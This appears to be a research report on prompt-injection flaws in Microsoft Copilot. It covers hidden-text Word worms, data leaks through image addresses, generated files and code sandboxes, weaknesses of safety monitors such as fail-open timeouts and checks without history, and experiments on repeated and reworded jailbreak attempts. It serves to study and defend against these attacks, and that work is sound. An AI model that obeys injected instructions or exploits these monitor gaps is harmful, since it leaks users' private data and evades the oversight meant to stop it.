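| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Not published | By June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | A link made Copilot send out the title of an email | The answer while the browser was displaying it |
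| ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2026 | April 2026 | CVE-2026-32193 | A document gave an attacker live control of the victim's Copilot | Prompts that arrived after the first trigger |
| ReLeak through Bing, Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 (all three chains) | 15 November 2026 | CVE-2026-124115 | An email caused a leak through an image address | Bing's request to the outside server |
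| ReLeak through generated files, Microsoft 365 Copilot | As above | 11 November 2026 | CVE-2026-124132 | An email caused a leak through a link in a new file | Background processing of the file |
| ReLeak through the code sandbox, Microsoft 365 Copilot | As above | 17 September 2026 | CVE-2026-78501 | An email made Copilot run code that sent data out | Network traffic from the sandbox |
| Word document flaw, Copilot for Word | March 2026 | Still open on 30 July 2026 after two attempts | None found | Hidden text altered a report and copied itself into the result | Instructions carried into the next document |

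CoSnitch and the postponed actions are directly relevant to repeated requests, because the researchers made progress by asking further questions or waiting for another turn. The smaller refusals in Rehberger's and Lahav's work are relevant for the same reason. SearchLeak and ReLeak show that the safeguards' coverage was incomplete, but they show nothing about persistence. Each needed only a single prompt, and a model that never changed its answers would have been just as exposed once it followed that prompt. ChatMate involved many prompts, but the researchers did not present them as a way to overcome a refusal through persistence.

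### Whether a fix closed the weakness or one wording

Microsoft has fixed most of these flaws, but as with Reprompt, it is often unclear whether a fix removed the weakness or only blocked one form of the attack. The Word document flaw is a useful example for examining this because Microsoft tried to fix it twice before the researcher published.

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed the flaw on 28 July 2026. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) quotes his description of how it spreads. A user asks Copilot to draft a new document from one that contains hidden instructions. Copilot treats the instructions as part of the user's request, changes the draft, and copies the instructions into it. When someone uses the new document as a source, the process repeats without the attacker's original file.

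*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example in which instructions in a document made Copilot halve the figures in a financial report. The instructions were in small white text, which Copilot could read normally because Word discards colour and font size before passing text to the model. A check that examined only documents from outside the organisation would miss the second document to carry the instructions, since a colleague would have produced it with Copilot.

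Microsoft made two changes in the 144 days between Måløy's report and his disclosure. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that one was a model upgrade and that Måløy could still reproduce the attack afterwards. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack still worked after both changes. Neither article makes clear whether Måløy could reuse the original text or had to write a new version.

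Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* reports that the changes "raised the bar for the original payloads" but that, according to Måløy, the broader class of attack remained reproducible. If so, Microsoft had made particular wordings less effective without removing the weakness. Gridinsoft, a security vendor, was summarising Måløy's findings, not testing them, and "raised the bar" could mean anything from slightly weakening the original payloads to blocking them almost completely.

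A better test would run the original text and a set of new wordings before and after each change, with the same number of attempts each time. If the original stopped working while the new wordings succeeded as often as before, Microsoft would have blocked only that wording. If both succeeded less often, the model would have become more resistant in general. Måløy responsibly withheld the exact text because the flaw was still open, so outsiders can't run this comparison.

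Some of the other cases suggest that Microsoft closed individual routes. It had patched SearchLeak by June 2026, but by 20 August Cato's researchers had reported another chain in which Bing carried data to an outside server. In April it fixed ChatMate's sandbox escape, which Rubrik's researchers had found, and Cato's researchers later reported a different way to send data out of the sandbox. The new attacks may have relied on unrelated bugs, so they do not prove that the earlier patches were poor, but they show that data could still get out by another route after one was patched.

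Varonis reported in December 2025 that a link could run a prompt automatically. Microsoft fixed Reprompt, which began the same way, in January 2026, but did not release the patches for CoSnitch until August.

When Rehberger retried the Edge attack a few weeks before his talk, Copilot consistently blocked the document, and Microsoft told him that it could no longer reproduce the attack either. He suspects that Microsoft had added guardrails and input filters. He guesses that the December memory fix similarly relied on training the model further and blocking incoming content. Such fixes depend on recognising an attack, so a new wording could still get through.

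Some fixes would work even if Copilot didn't recognize the attack. Taler recommends cleaning an answer when the browser displays it, which would have stopped SearchLeak's image request however the attacker had worded the prompt. ChatMate's CVE covers a bug in the software that ran the sandbox. Fixing that bug could stop the escape even if Copilot still agreed to run the disguised code. But Copilot would still refuse such code inconsistently, which could matter again if someone found another way out of the sandbox.

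### Case reports as evidence

A case report can prove that a failure was possible in the version the researchers tested. One successful SearchLeak attack is enough to refute a claim that Copilot always cleaned its answers before data could leave. Microsoft's response can strengthen such a report. On 12 November 2025, the company confirmed that it could reproduce Rehberger's main data leak, and it later paid him a reward. According to HeadTopics, it also paid $48,000 for ChatMate. These payments are good evidence that the flaws existed, but they do not confirm every detail of the researchers' explanations.

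None of the reports supports an estimate of how often an attack would succeed. Researchers publish the attacks that work, and companies pay rewards for flaws, not failed attempts. Security vendors have a commercial reason to choose the most dramatic result. For example, the ReLeak researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, but Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many prompts the agents tried.

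If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A video of the successful attempt would look exactly like a video of a prompt that works every time. The less reliable prompt would pose a much smaller risk to a user who receives a single malicious email, but an attacker who can send thousands might be satisfied with either.

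Embrace The Red reports that Copilot "reliably" opened the preview when the planted text included an instruction to do so, and Lahav says it rarely refused disguised code. Neither gives a count, and both descriptions could fit a wide range of success rates. Rehberger's failed retest is valuable because these disclosures rarely include negative results, but he gives no count either.

Comparing numbers of disclosures would be just as misleading. A product with many users and generous rewards attracts more researchers, so more published flaws may mean only that more people looked. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their findings show that similar attacks were still possible about 18 months later, but not whether they had become much harder to find, because neither disclosure includes a record of failed attempts.

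This limitation matters less for SearchLeak than for CoSnitch. In SearchLeak, the browser sent its request before the cleaning began, so the cleaning could not have stopped it on any attempt. Attempts could differ only in whether the model followed the prompt. CoSnitch depended on the model's answers from the start, and nobody can tell from one published conversation whether another researcher asking similar questions would have learned about the link setting within ten minutes or not at all.

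## Why checking requests one at a time does not secure a sequence

A safeguard that handles a single request correctly can still fail over a sequence. It may not run at later steps, the harm may come from a combination of steps, or an attacker may keep trying until the safeguard fails. Running the safeguard at every step solves only the first problem. Catching a harmful combination also requires a record of earlier steps. An attacker with unlimited tries will eventually get past any safeguard that occasionally fails.

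### Checking every access

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies this rule to AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks in many steps, and requires the check on each access attempt, "not just the first". The leak check in Reprompt broke this rule.

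Complete mediation also requires a check on every route to an object, and developers can easily miscount the routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks what AI agents do, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 routes from agent to system were checked. A later count on the running system found 59 routes, 43 of them checked. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where an agent calls its tools covers only the actions the agent declares. ChatMate's escape from the sandbox was not a declared action, so a monitor there would have missed it.

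A check that runs before every action can still let actions through if it doesn't answer in time. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, a customer can connect an outside monitor. According to Microsoft's documentation, the orchestrator queries the monitor about every proposed tool call. The monitor has one second to answer. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported in September 2025 that an agent went ahead if it received no answer in time, and Microsoft's own description confirms this. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for one such monitor, now describes a setting that determines whether the action is allowed or blocked in that case.

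Fail-safe defaults, another of the 1975 principles, favours blocking an action until the check is finished. A slow check then interrupts the task, which someone will notice. With approval by default, the action would go ahead unchecked whenever the check is slow, and probably nobody would notice.

The same connection can only allow or block a tool call as a whole. CrowdStrike says that if a customer writes a rule to edit the data, the rule only reports the problem and the call goes through. A customer who wanted to remove a secret from an address, as Copilot Personal did on its first request, would have to block the request instead.

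### The gap between check and use

Developers can save time by storing the result of a check and reusing it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about this because the authority may change after the check, and the system must then update the stored result.

In a related flaw, called time of check to time of use, a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if the check still held. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this flaw in LLM agents and included a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks. In its setting, an agent validates a file or a response from another service, and someone alters it before the agent uses it. Three countermeasures together reduced the rate of these vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other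 paper on the subject, which reported the flaw in ten open-source browser agents. The flaw arises there because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

Reprompt was a simpler failure because nothing changed between the two requests. In SearchLeak, the use came before the check. Checking again at the moment of use would help in all of these cases, but an agent that reads a changing web page must also act on the version it checked.

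A user's approval can become outdated too, as the consent to a Gmail connection did in CoSnitch. *Agenra* (2026) describes single-use approvals. A monitor uses up each approval before the tool runs, so the next call needs a new one. The monitor does not assess whether the user was right to approve.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) shows that stored results can also help. In this system, an LLM decides whether a programming agent's access to a resource is necessary and safe, and the system reuses that decision for the rest of the run. Once the LLM has refused access to a file, an attacker can't get another chance of a mistaken approval by repeating the request. Reusing an approval is riskier, because opening a file may be harmless at the start of a task but harmful after the agent has read a hostile web page. The LLM can also extend an approval to everything under a parent resource, such as all the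 files in a folder.

### Two allowed steps with a forbidden result

An assistant may need to read private files for some tasks and open outside addresses for others. Suppose its developer permits both, but forbids opening an outside address after reading a private file. A check that considers only the type of the current step must always allow or always block each type. If it allows both, it also allows the forbidden sequence. If it blocks reading private files, the assistant can no longer summarise them, and if it blocks opening outside addresses, the assistant can no longer look up the weather. Better detection cannot solve this, because neither step is wrong by itself.

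A monitor needs to store only one fact about earlier actions to enforce a rule like this. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor with two states for almost the same rule. In the first state, the program has not read a file and may send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, and from then on it stops the program if it tries to send anything.

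The developer must also decide how long the monitor's memory lasts. If it resets at the end of each turn, an attacker can have the assistant read the file in one turn and open the address in the next, much as Rehberger postponed an action until the user replied. If it never resets, an assistant that has read one private file cannot open a web page for the rest of the conversation, even to answer an unrelated question.

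A single-step check could look for private data in the address, as Copilot's leak check did. This works when the data is recognisable, but not when the same request would be harmless in one conversation and a leak in another. If an assistant opens one of two ordinary-looking pages depending on whether a private message mentions a job offer, neither address contains anything private, but the owner of the pages learns whether the message mentions one.

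*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) states that a check that ignores history must make errors if identical tool calls need different decisions after different histories. Suppose that 5 of every 100 identical web requests are made after the assistant has read a private file. A check without that information can allow all 100 and miss 5 leaks, or block all 100 and stop 95 harmless requests.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) gives an example with two real tools, one that reads database records and one that updates projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each passes an initial review, which rejects a single tool only if it can both access sensitive data and communicate with the outside. When an agent uses the first tool and then the second, the system blocks the workflow because the two together could send sensitive data out.

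Blocking every such pair would be too crude for many tasks. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent has to read the transactions before it can pay anyone. A list of permitted tools would let it pay any amount to anyone, whereas a rule that uses earlier results can limit payments to the senders and amounts in last week's transactions.

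Some rules depend on a running total. In a hospital example from *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an agent brings forward several patients' discharges, each for a good reason, but the decisions together break a limit on observation time.

A check can therefore run before every action and still lack the information it needs to detect a harmful sequence. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who influences the order of an agent's actions may cause harm without exceeding the agent's permissions, and recommends a Defender check on each action before it runs. If that check considered only the proposed action, it would allow the agent to read the file and then open the address. The outside monitor in Copilot Studio receives the user's prompt and recent conversation along with the proposed tool call. A vendor could use this information to check sequences of actions, but the connection does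 not guarantee that the vendor has done so.

A check that has access to the history may still not use it well. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compared safeguards on simulated office workflows. Under a rule that judged one step at a time, 10% of workflows ended in a policy violation, compared with 12% under a rule that could read the earlier steps but did not work out which facts mattered for the policy. The second rule did somewhat better on a broader measure of risk. Schneider's monitor, by contrast, works because it records the one fact that its rule depends on.

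### Rules that require comparing runs

Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's theory, note that a monitor can enforce rules about access history by observing a single run. No such monitor can enforce certain other rules, even if it keeps a complete record. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. On one occasion, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers two o'clock. On another, the same hours are free, but the user is busy with a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers four o'clock. Each offer is a proper reply, and only comparing them reveals that the hidden reason affected the choice.

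The rule requires that two runs with the same permitted information lead to the same disclosure. Only a pair of runs can break this rule, so a monitor that examines one run at a time must either raise false alarms or miss every violation. Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost every step of a violation when shown one action at a time, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together. None of the six existing safeguards in the paper's survey compares runs.

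A developer could avoid the problem by blocking every reply after the assistant reads the reason for an appointment, but this would also block harmless replies. Comparing runs has limits too, because a few runs may differ only through the randomness in an LLM's answers. The Copilot cases were less subtle. The data left in a single run or a few linked conversations, so a monitor that kept a record of the relevant steps could in principle have caught it.

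### The odds over repeated attempts

Even a check that covers every step and has all the relevant history may sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of reaching a particular goal on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

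1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. It passes 50% at the 35th attempt. In a test with only one attempt per goal, the same safeguard would stop about 98% of attacks.

Goals are rarely equally hard, however. Suppose that half of them have a 4% chance of success per attempt (p), and that the safeguard always stops the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 2%, but the success rate at k attempts, the share of goals reached at least once in k tries, grows differently than it would if p were 2% for every goal.

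| Attempts per goal | All goals have p = 2% | Half have p = 4%, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |

A tester could hardly tell the two situations apart after ten attempts, but after a hundred they call for different responses. In the mixed case, the attacker has by then reached almost every vulnerable goal and gains little from further attempts, so the developer should find out what those goals have in common.

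Real data resembles the mixed case, but with a wide range of probabilities instead of two. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines repeated attempts to make several AI models answer 159 harmful prompts. The success rate for each prompt followed the formula, but the average over all prompts usually rose much more slowly because a few prompts had a very low chance of success. One small Llama model was an exception because every prompt eventually worked on it.

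*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how p, the chance that a single attempt reaches a goal, varies across goals. It uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the share of goals not yet reached falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts and a smaller α means that more goals have a very low p. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the unreached goals still unreached. If every goal had a p of 2%, only about 16% of the goals unreached after 10 attempts would still be unreached after 100.

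A one-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They also used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Each prediction applies only to the mix of goals, attack and model that the tester measured.

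No test can show that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero. If p were 3%, an attacker would still have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Even if 100 attempts at a goal all fail, someone who makes 1,000 may succeed.

### Attempts that affect one another

Repeated attempts are often not independent. If a model runs without randomness, sending it the same text a hundred times may amount to one attempt. The same is true if the system stores a refusal and returns it each time. If all the attempts are in one conversation, the model receives its earlier refusals along with the new request, which may make it more likely to refuse again or give the user something to argue against.

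An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula suggests. If the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker has about a 49% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 18% if it stays at 2%. Learning can also let an attacker achieve a goal that no number of identical requests would have achieved, as in CoSnitch.

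*Causality Laundering* (2026) examines how refusals can themselves reveal information. But *Kairos* requires its monitor to tell the agent when it refuses an action, because otherwise the agent would continue as though the action had happened. Kang and colleagues designed their verifier to name the missing requirement, such as the customer's confirmation, so that an honest agent can correct the mistake, but an attacker could use the same message to work out what to forge.

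Limiting the number of attempts helps whether or not the attacker learns from them. In Copilot Studio, when the outside monitor blocks a message, the agent stops processing and the user sees that their message was blocked. An injected instruction to start again after a refusal, like the one in Reprompt's link, would not get a second try in that turn. However, the user could still send another message, and an attacker could still send the injection to other people.

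### Recording outcomes by position

In the basic formula, the tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a safeguard checks only once, however, an attempt's outcome depends on its position in the sequence. A tester therefore has to record the outcome at each position, not only whether an attack succeeded within two attempts.

The marker-phrase test can do this if the tester repeats it many times in new conversations and counts the pairs in which one request kept the phrase and the other removed it. If a safeguard fails at random with the same probability each time, the two orders are equally likely, whatever that probability is. This holds even if some phrases leak more easily than others, because each pair uses the same phrase twice. The chance that the phrase would be removed first in all of ten such pairs is then 1 in 1,024.

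A consistent order rules out random lapses but does not prove that the check ran only once. The model might treat a repeated request differently because it is a repeat. Changing the sequence distinguishes between these two explanations.

| Sequence of requests | If the check covers only the first web request in a turn | If the safeguard lapses at random | If repetition changes the model's decision |
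|---|---|---|---|
| Marker phrase twice in one turn | Removed, then sent | Both mixed orders equally common | Sent more often the second time |
| Harmless address, then marker phrase | Sent | Sent at the usual rate | Sent at the usual rate, since nothing has been repeated |
| Marker phrase once in each of two conversations | Removed both times | Sent at the usual rate both times | Sent at the usual rate both times |

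The sequence that starts with a harmless address is the most informative. If the phrase gets through after an unrelated request, the attacker does not need to repeat a request, only to send a different one first. Adding a new user message between two requests would show whether the check resumes at the start of each turn.

Complete mediation, which means checking every request, would reduce the risk of a leak but not eliminate it. If Microsoft extended a leak check with a 2% error rate to every request, the second request would no longer be guaranteed to succeed. The chance of a leak within two requests would fall from nearly 100% to about 4%, but it would still grow with further attempts, according to the formula.

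### The cost of checking every step

The same arithmetic applies to harmless tasks. If a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of being interrupted (1 − 0.99^20). At 50 steps the chance is 39%. To interrupt only 1% of 20-step tasks, the check could wrongly stop no more than about one step in 2,000.

These errors are unlikely to be independent either. If they all fell on a tenth of tasks, at a rate of 10% per step, the average would still be 1% per step, but only about 9% of 20-step tasks would be interrupted. People who needed the affected tasks would be interrupted about 88% of the time and would have good reason to switch the check off.

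Real attacks are also rare. If one step in 10,000 is hostile, a check that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. A user or administrator who is used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

Some checks interfered with harmless tasks more than in this example. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that a strict check on the details of each tool call, such as the recipient, blocked all 50 attacks but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. On simulated airline requests, Kang and colleagues tested a safeguard that examined only the details of the pending call. It reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed correctly in all four trials from 72% to 58%, although it helped GPT 5.4.

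Many of these false alarms come from missing history. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation with the customer from one version of their verifier, it approved none of the legitimate changes in 104 simulations, because it had no record of whether the customer had agreed to them. Giving a check more history can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, if the check can interpret that history.

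Monitoring also adds delay. If a monitor in Copilot Studio used its full second on each of 20 consecutive tool calls, the user would wait up to 20 seconds longer. *Kairos* avoids some of this delay by letting the agent work in a staging area and checking its actions only when they are about to take effect outside it. This takes less time if violations are rare. It helps less when the next step depends on a reply from an outside website, since the agent cannot continue until the monitor releases the request.

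### Whether cost explains the missing checks

Designers limit checks to save time and money. *AgentBouncer* reuses earlier decisions, and Copilot Studio's one-second limit keeps a slow monitor from delaying the agent. Kang and colleagues exempt tool calls that only read information, which is reasonable for an airline whose main concern is an improper booking or refund. The same exemption would be dangerous in Copilot, where a request to open a web page can leak private data through the page's address.

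These examples make Varonis's guess that the gap Reprompt used was a performance decision more believable, but they do not explain why the check would cover only the first web request. An attacker can make the first request harmless and put the private data in the second, so checking only the first gives little protection for the processing it requires. False alarms are also a weak explanation, because Copilot's leak check edited the address and let the request continue. A mistaken edit might spoil one search, but it would not necessarily stop the whole task.

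Microsoft considers a check on every tool call practical in at least one product, Copilot Studio. But that check is optional and the customer has to supply the monitor, so Microsoft does not bear the full cost of running it. Microsoft might decide differently for a consumer assistant with millions of users. It has given no explanation, so a mistake remains as likely as a deliberate saving.

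## Experiments on repeated and rephrased requests

The Copilot disclosures show that a blocked request can succeed later, but not how often. Researchers have measured this in language models by sending many requests under fixed conditions and counting the successes. Most of their experiments test jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A few test indirect prompt injection.

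The meaning of a success depends on whether the researchers started a new conversation for each attempt. If the model refuses a request in one conversation and answers it in a new one, its refusals are inconsistent. If it refuses and then answers in the same conversation, the follow-up request may have reversed the refusal, or the model might have given that answer anyway.

### The same request in new conversations

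*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model changes its answer to an identical request. The test used 876 harmful requests and four fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of five random seeds and four temperatures, with no system prompt or earlier messages. Temperature sets how much randomness the model uses when it picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the word it rates most likely.

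Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
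| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Llama returned identical text in all five runs for 73% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to small rounding differences in the graphics processors. A developer who sets the temperature to zero therefore cannot assume that the model will repeat a refusal.

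Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 had returned five identical texts. Others were changes between a refusal and a partial answer, which matter less to an attacker than a change to full compliance. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with a changed label falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often a model fully complied on one attempt but not on another.

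The inconsistency was concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request had the same label. None of the 15 about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that the models had clearer training on self-harm than on whether reproducing a text counts as harm. If that is right, a model may also respond inconsistently to a request to put a user's name in a web address, which is harmless in some settings but leaks the name in others, though Larsen did not test such requests.

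### How much an attacker gains by repeating a request

Larsen's data also show how often repeated attempts succeed. The 876 requests and four models make 3,504 combinations, and in 454 of them, or 13%, the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. About 6% of all responses fully complied. If every combination had had the same 6% chance on each run, about 70% of them would have produced a success within 20 runs. The actual figure was much lower because the successes were concentrated in a minority of combinations, as in the mixed case in the previous section.

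Larsen calculates that, among combinations that produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs, the median number of attempts before the first full compliance was two, and 69% would yield one within five attempts. Those 69% make up about 9% of all combinations. Because the calculation covers only combinations that succeeded within 20 runs, it cannot describe requests that succeed once in a thousand attempts.

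Larsen advises testers to run each request several times, with more runs at higher temperatures. For Llama, a single response matched the most common label in the 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. The most common label is a reasonable measure of a model's typical behaviour, but it can hide the rare answers that matter to an attacker. If a model refuses a request 19 times and answers it once, a tester who reports only the most common label would record the request as safe.

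The requests were plain, without the disguises that attackers use, and the models were small. Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently.

### Repeated injections against an agent

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a framework that gives an agent simulated tools and an ordinary task, and places an attacker's instruction in the data the agent reads while doing the task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

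CAISI chose five such tasks, including sending a login code to a stranger, running a malicious program, and emailing out the user's largest files before deleting them. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% after 25 attempts. An agent that followed an injected instruction on one attempt and ignored it on another was inconsistent in the same way as Larsen's models, but here the attacker, not the user, benefits from each new attempt. An attacker could send the same email to one person 25 times, or to 25 people.

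If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others. CAISI's results for individual tasks fit this, with a high success rate for the malicious program and a low one for the theft of files. But CAISI warns against ignoring the theft of files, because a rare success would do far more harm than sending a benign email to the wrong person.

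New attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did in these tests. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time in a simulated office environment. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, for which the testers had not designed them.

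The 70-point gain from new attacks and the 23-point gain from repetition are not directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and repetition started from a much higher success rate. They still show that a low success rate for known attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. A test that only repeated the older attack 25 times could have missed most of the risk.

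### What a red-teaming competition measures

In a red-teaming competition, many people attack the same systems and learn from failed attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the Claude tests, summarises a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The agents were based on 13 leading models, and participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

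Every model failed at least once, but that could be true of very weak agents or fairly strong ones. If the participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. Even an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, independent of the others, would have had about an 85% chance of failing at least once. CAISI reports that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that the more capable models were not always more secure, but it gives no rates for individual models in its summary.

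A competition also does not give a success rate at a fixed number of attempts. Participants choose which model to attack, drop ideas that fail and build on those that work. This is closer to how a real attacker works than 25 identical attempts are, but the results combine the effects of repetition, rewording and skill.

After the contest, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models. The most useful finding for defenders was that attacks developed against the more secure models were especially likely to work on the less secure ones, while the reverse did not hold. Someone targeting a less secure model could therefore make all their failed attempts on a more secure one, then use the finished attack on the target once. A limit on repeated attempts would not stop this, and it would not trigger an alert based on repeated failures.

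### Asking again after a refusal

Users often repeat a request after it is refused. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. Their paper, *SoK*, reviews multi-turn jailbreaks and reports its own experiments with 100 harmful requests and four models. In one condition, they made each request directly. In a second, which they call persistence, an attacking model slightly reworded the request after each refusal and tried again, up to ten times, without adding any harmless context. In a third, the conversation began with safe, related topics and moved gradually towards the forbidden request.

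GPT-4o scored every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A request counted as a success if at least one response scored 4 or more.

| Target model | Direct request | Up to ten reworded retries | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Ten retries raised the success rate by two to six percentage points, or two to six extra successes among the 100 requests in each condition. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so chance could account for some of the difference. But a large effect would have been visible. If each attempt against GPT-4o had had an independent 12% chance of success, the original request and ten retries together would have succeeded about 75% of the time, rather than the observed 18%.

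The retries may have achieved so little because the model refused certain requests so firmly that no small change of wording could help. Its earlier refusals may also have influenced it to refuse again, since they were part of the text it received each time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because Li and colleagues did not send the same reworded requests in new conversations. Larsen's results suggest that firm refusals could explain much of the effect. The models in that experiment received no earlier refusals, yet 20 attempts raised the share of successful requests only from 6% to 13%. The two experiments used different models, requests and judges, so the similarity between their results is only suggestive.

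Without the missing comparison, the extra successes can't all be counted as reversed refusals. The model did refuse and then comply in the same conversation, but the attacker only changed the wording slightly and added no argument, and the new wording might have worked as an opening message. The two to six points are therefore best read as an upper limit on what plain persistence contributed to reversals in this test.

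This experiment also doesn't cover a user who responds to a refusal with a reason, such as a claim that the rule's owner has approved an exception. The persistence attempts included no such arguments, and the gradual escalation attempts introduced context before the forbidden request. The results therefore don't show how often a false claim of authority would reverse a refusal.

### A different question after a failed attack

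In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also measured what happens after a first attempt fails. They tested 15 models, including several versions of Llama and Qwen and one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Each conversation opened with one of 320 harmful requests, which an automated attack had altered to get past the model's safeguards. The researchers then asked an unrelated harmful question, with no attack added. They tried ten such questions for each opening request and repeated the experiment with four attack methods.

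On average, the second turn succeeded after the first had failed in 9% to 11% of cases, depending on the attack method. The rate varied much more between models, from below 2% for the two smaller Llama 2 models to as high as 35% for Zephyr, an open model with little resistance to attacks. For Claude 3 Sonnet it was between 3% and 8%. Yang and colleagues call these figures a ratio of instances, which could mean a share of all conversations or only of those in which the first attack failed. If it is a share of all conversations, the chance of success after a failure was higher.

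In these successes, the second question was different from the one that had failed, so they are not reversed refusals. The model may have refused to help with one crime and then answered a question about another that it would have answered anyway. To show that the earlier conversation made a difference, the researchers would have had to compare each question's success rate after a failed attack with its rate in a new conversation.

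Another of their measures comes closer to capturing inconsistent refusal. They counted questions that had failed as an opening request, even with an attack added, but succeeded at least once as the second question in some other conversation. These averaged 9% to 12% of questions. The model answered them in one setting but not in another, although the earlier messages were different. When the researchers increased the number of follow-up questions per opening request from 10 to 200 on two models, this figure almost doubled. Twenty times as many attempts produced fewer than twice as many new successes, which again suggests that a limited group of questions accounted for most of them.

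Yang and colleagues found much higher success rates when the first attack succeeded and the user then asked for more detail. Averaged over the models, these follow-ups worked 53% to 65% of the time. A safeguard that fails once may therefore let through much more than one answer. This weakness differs from giving in to a repeated request, because the assistant has not refused first.

### Whether long conversations do more than add attempts

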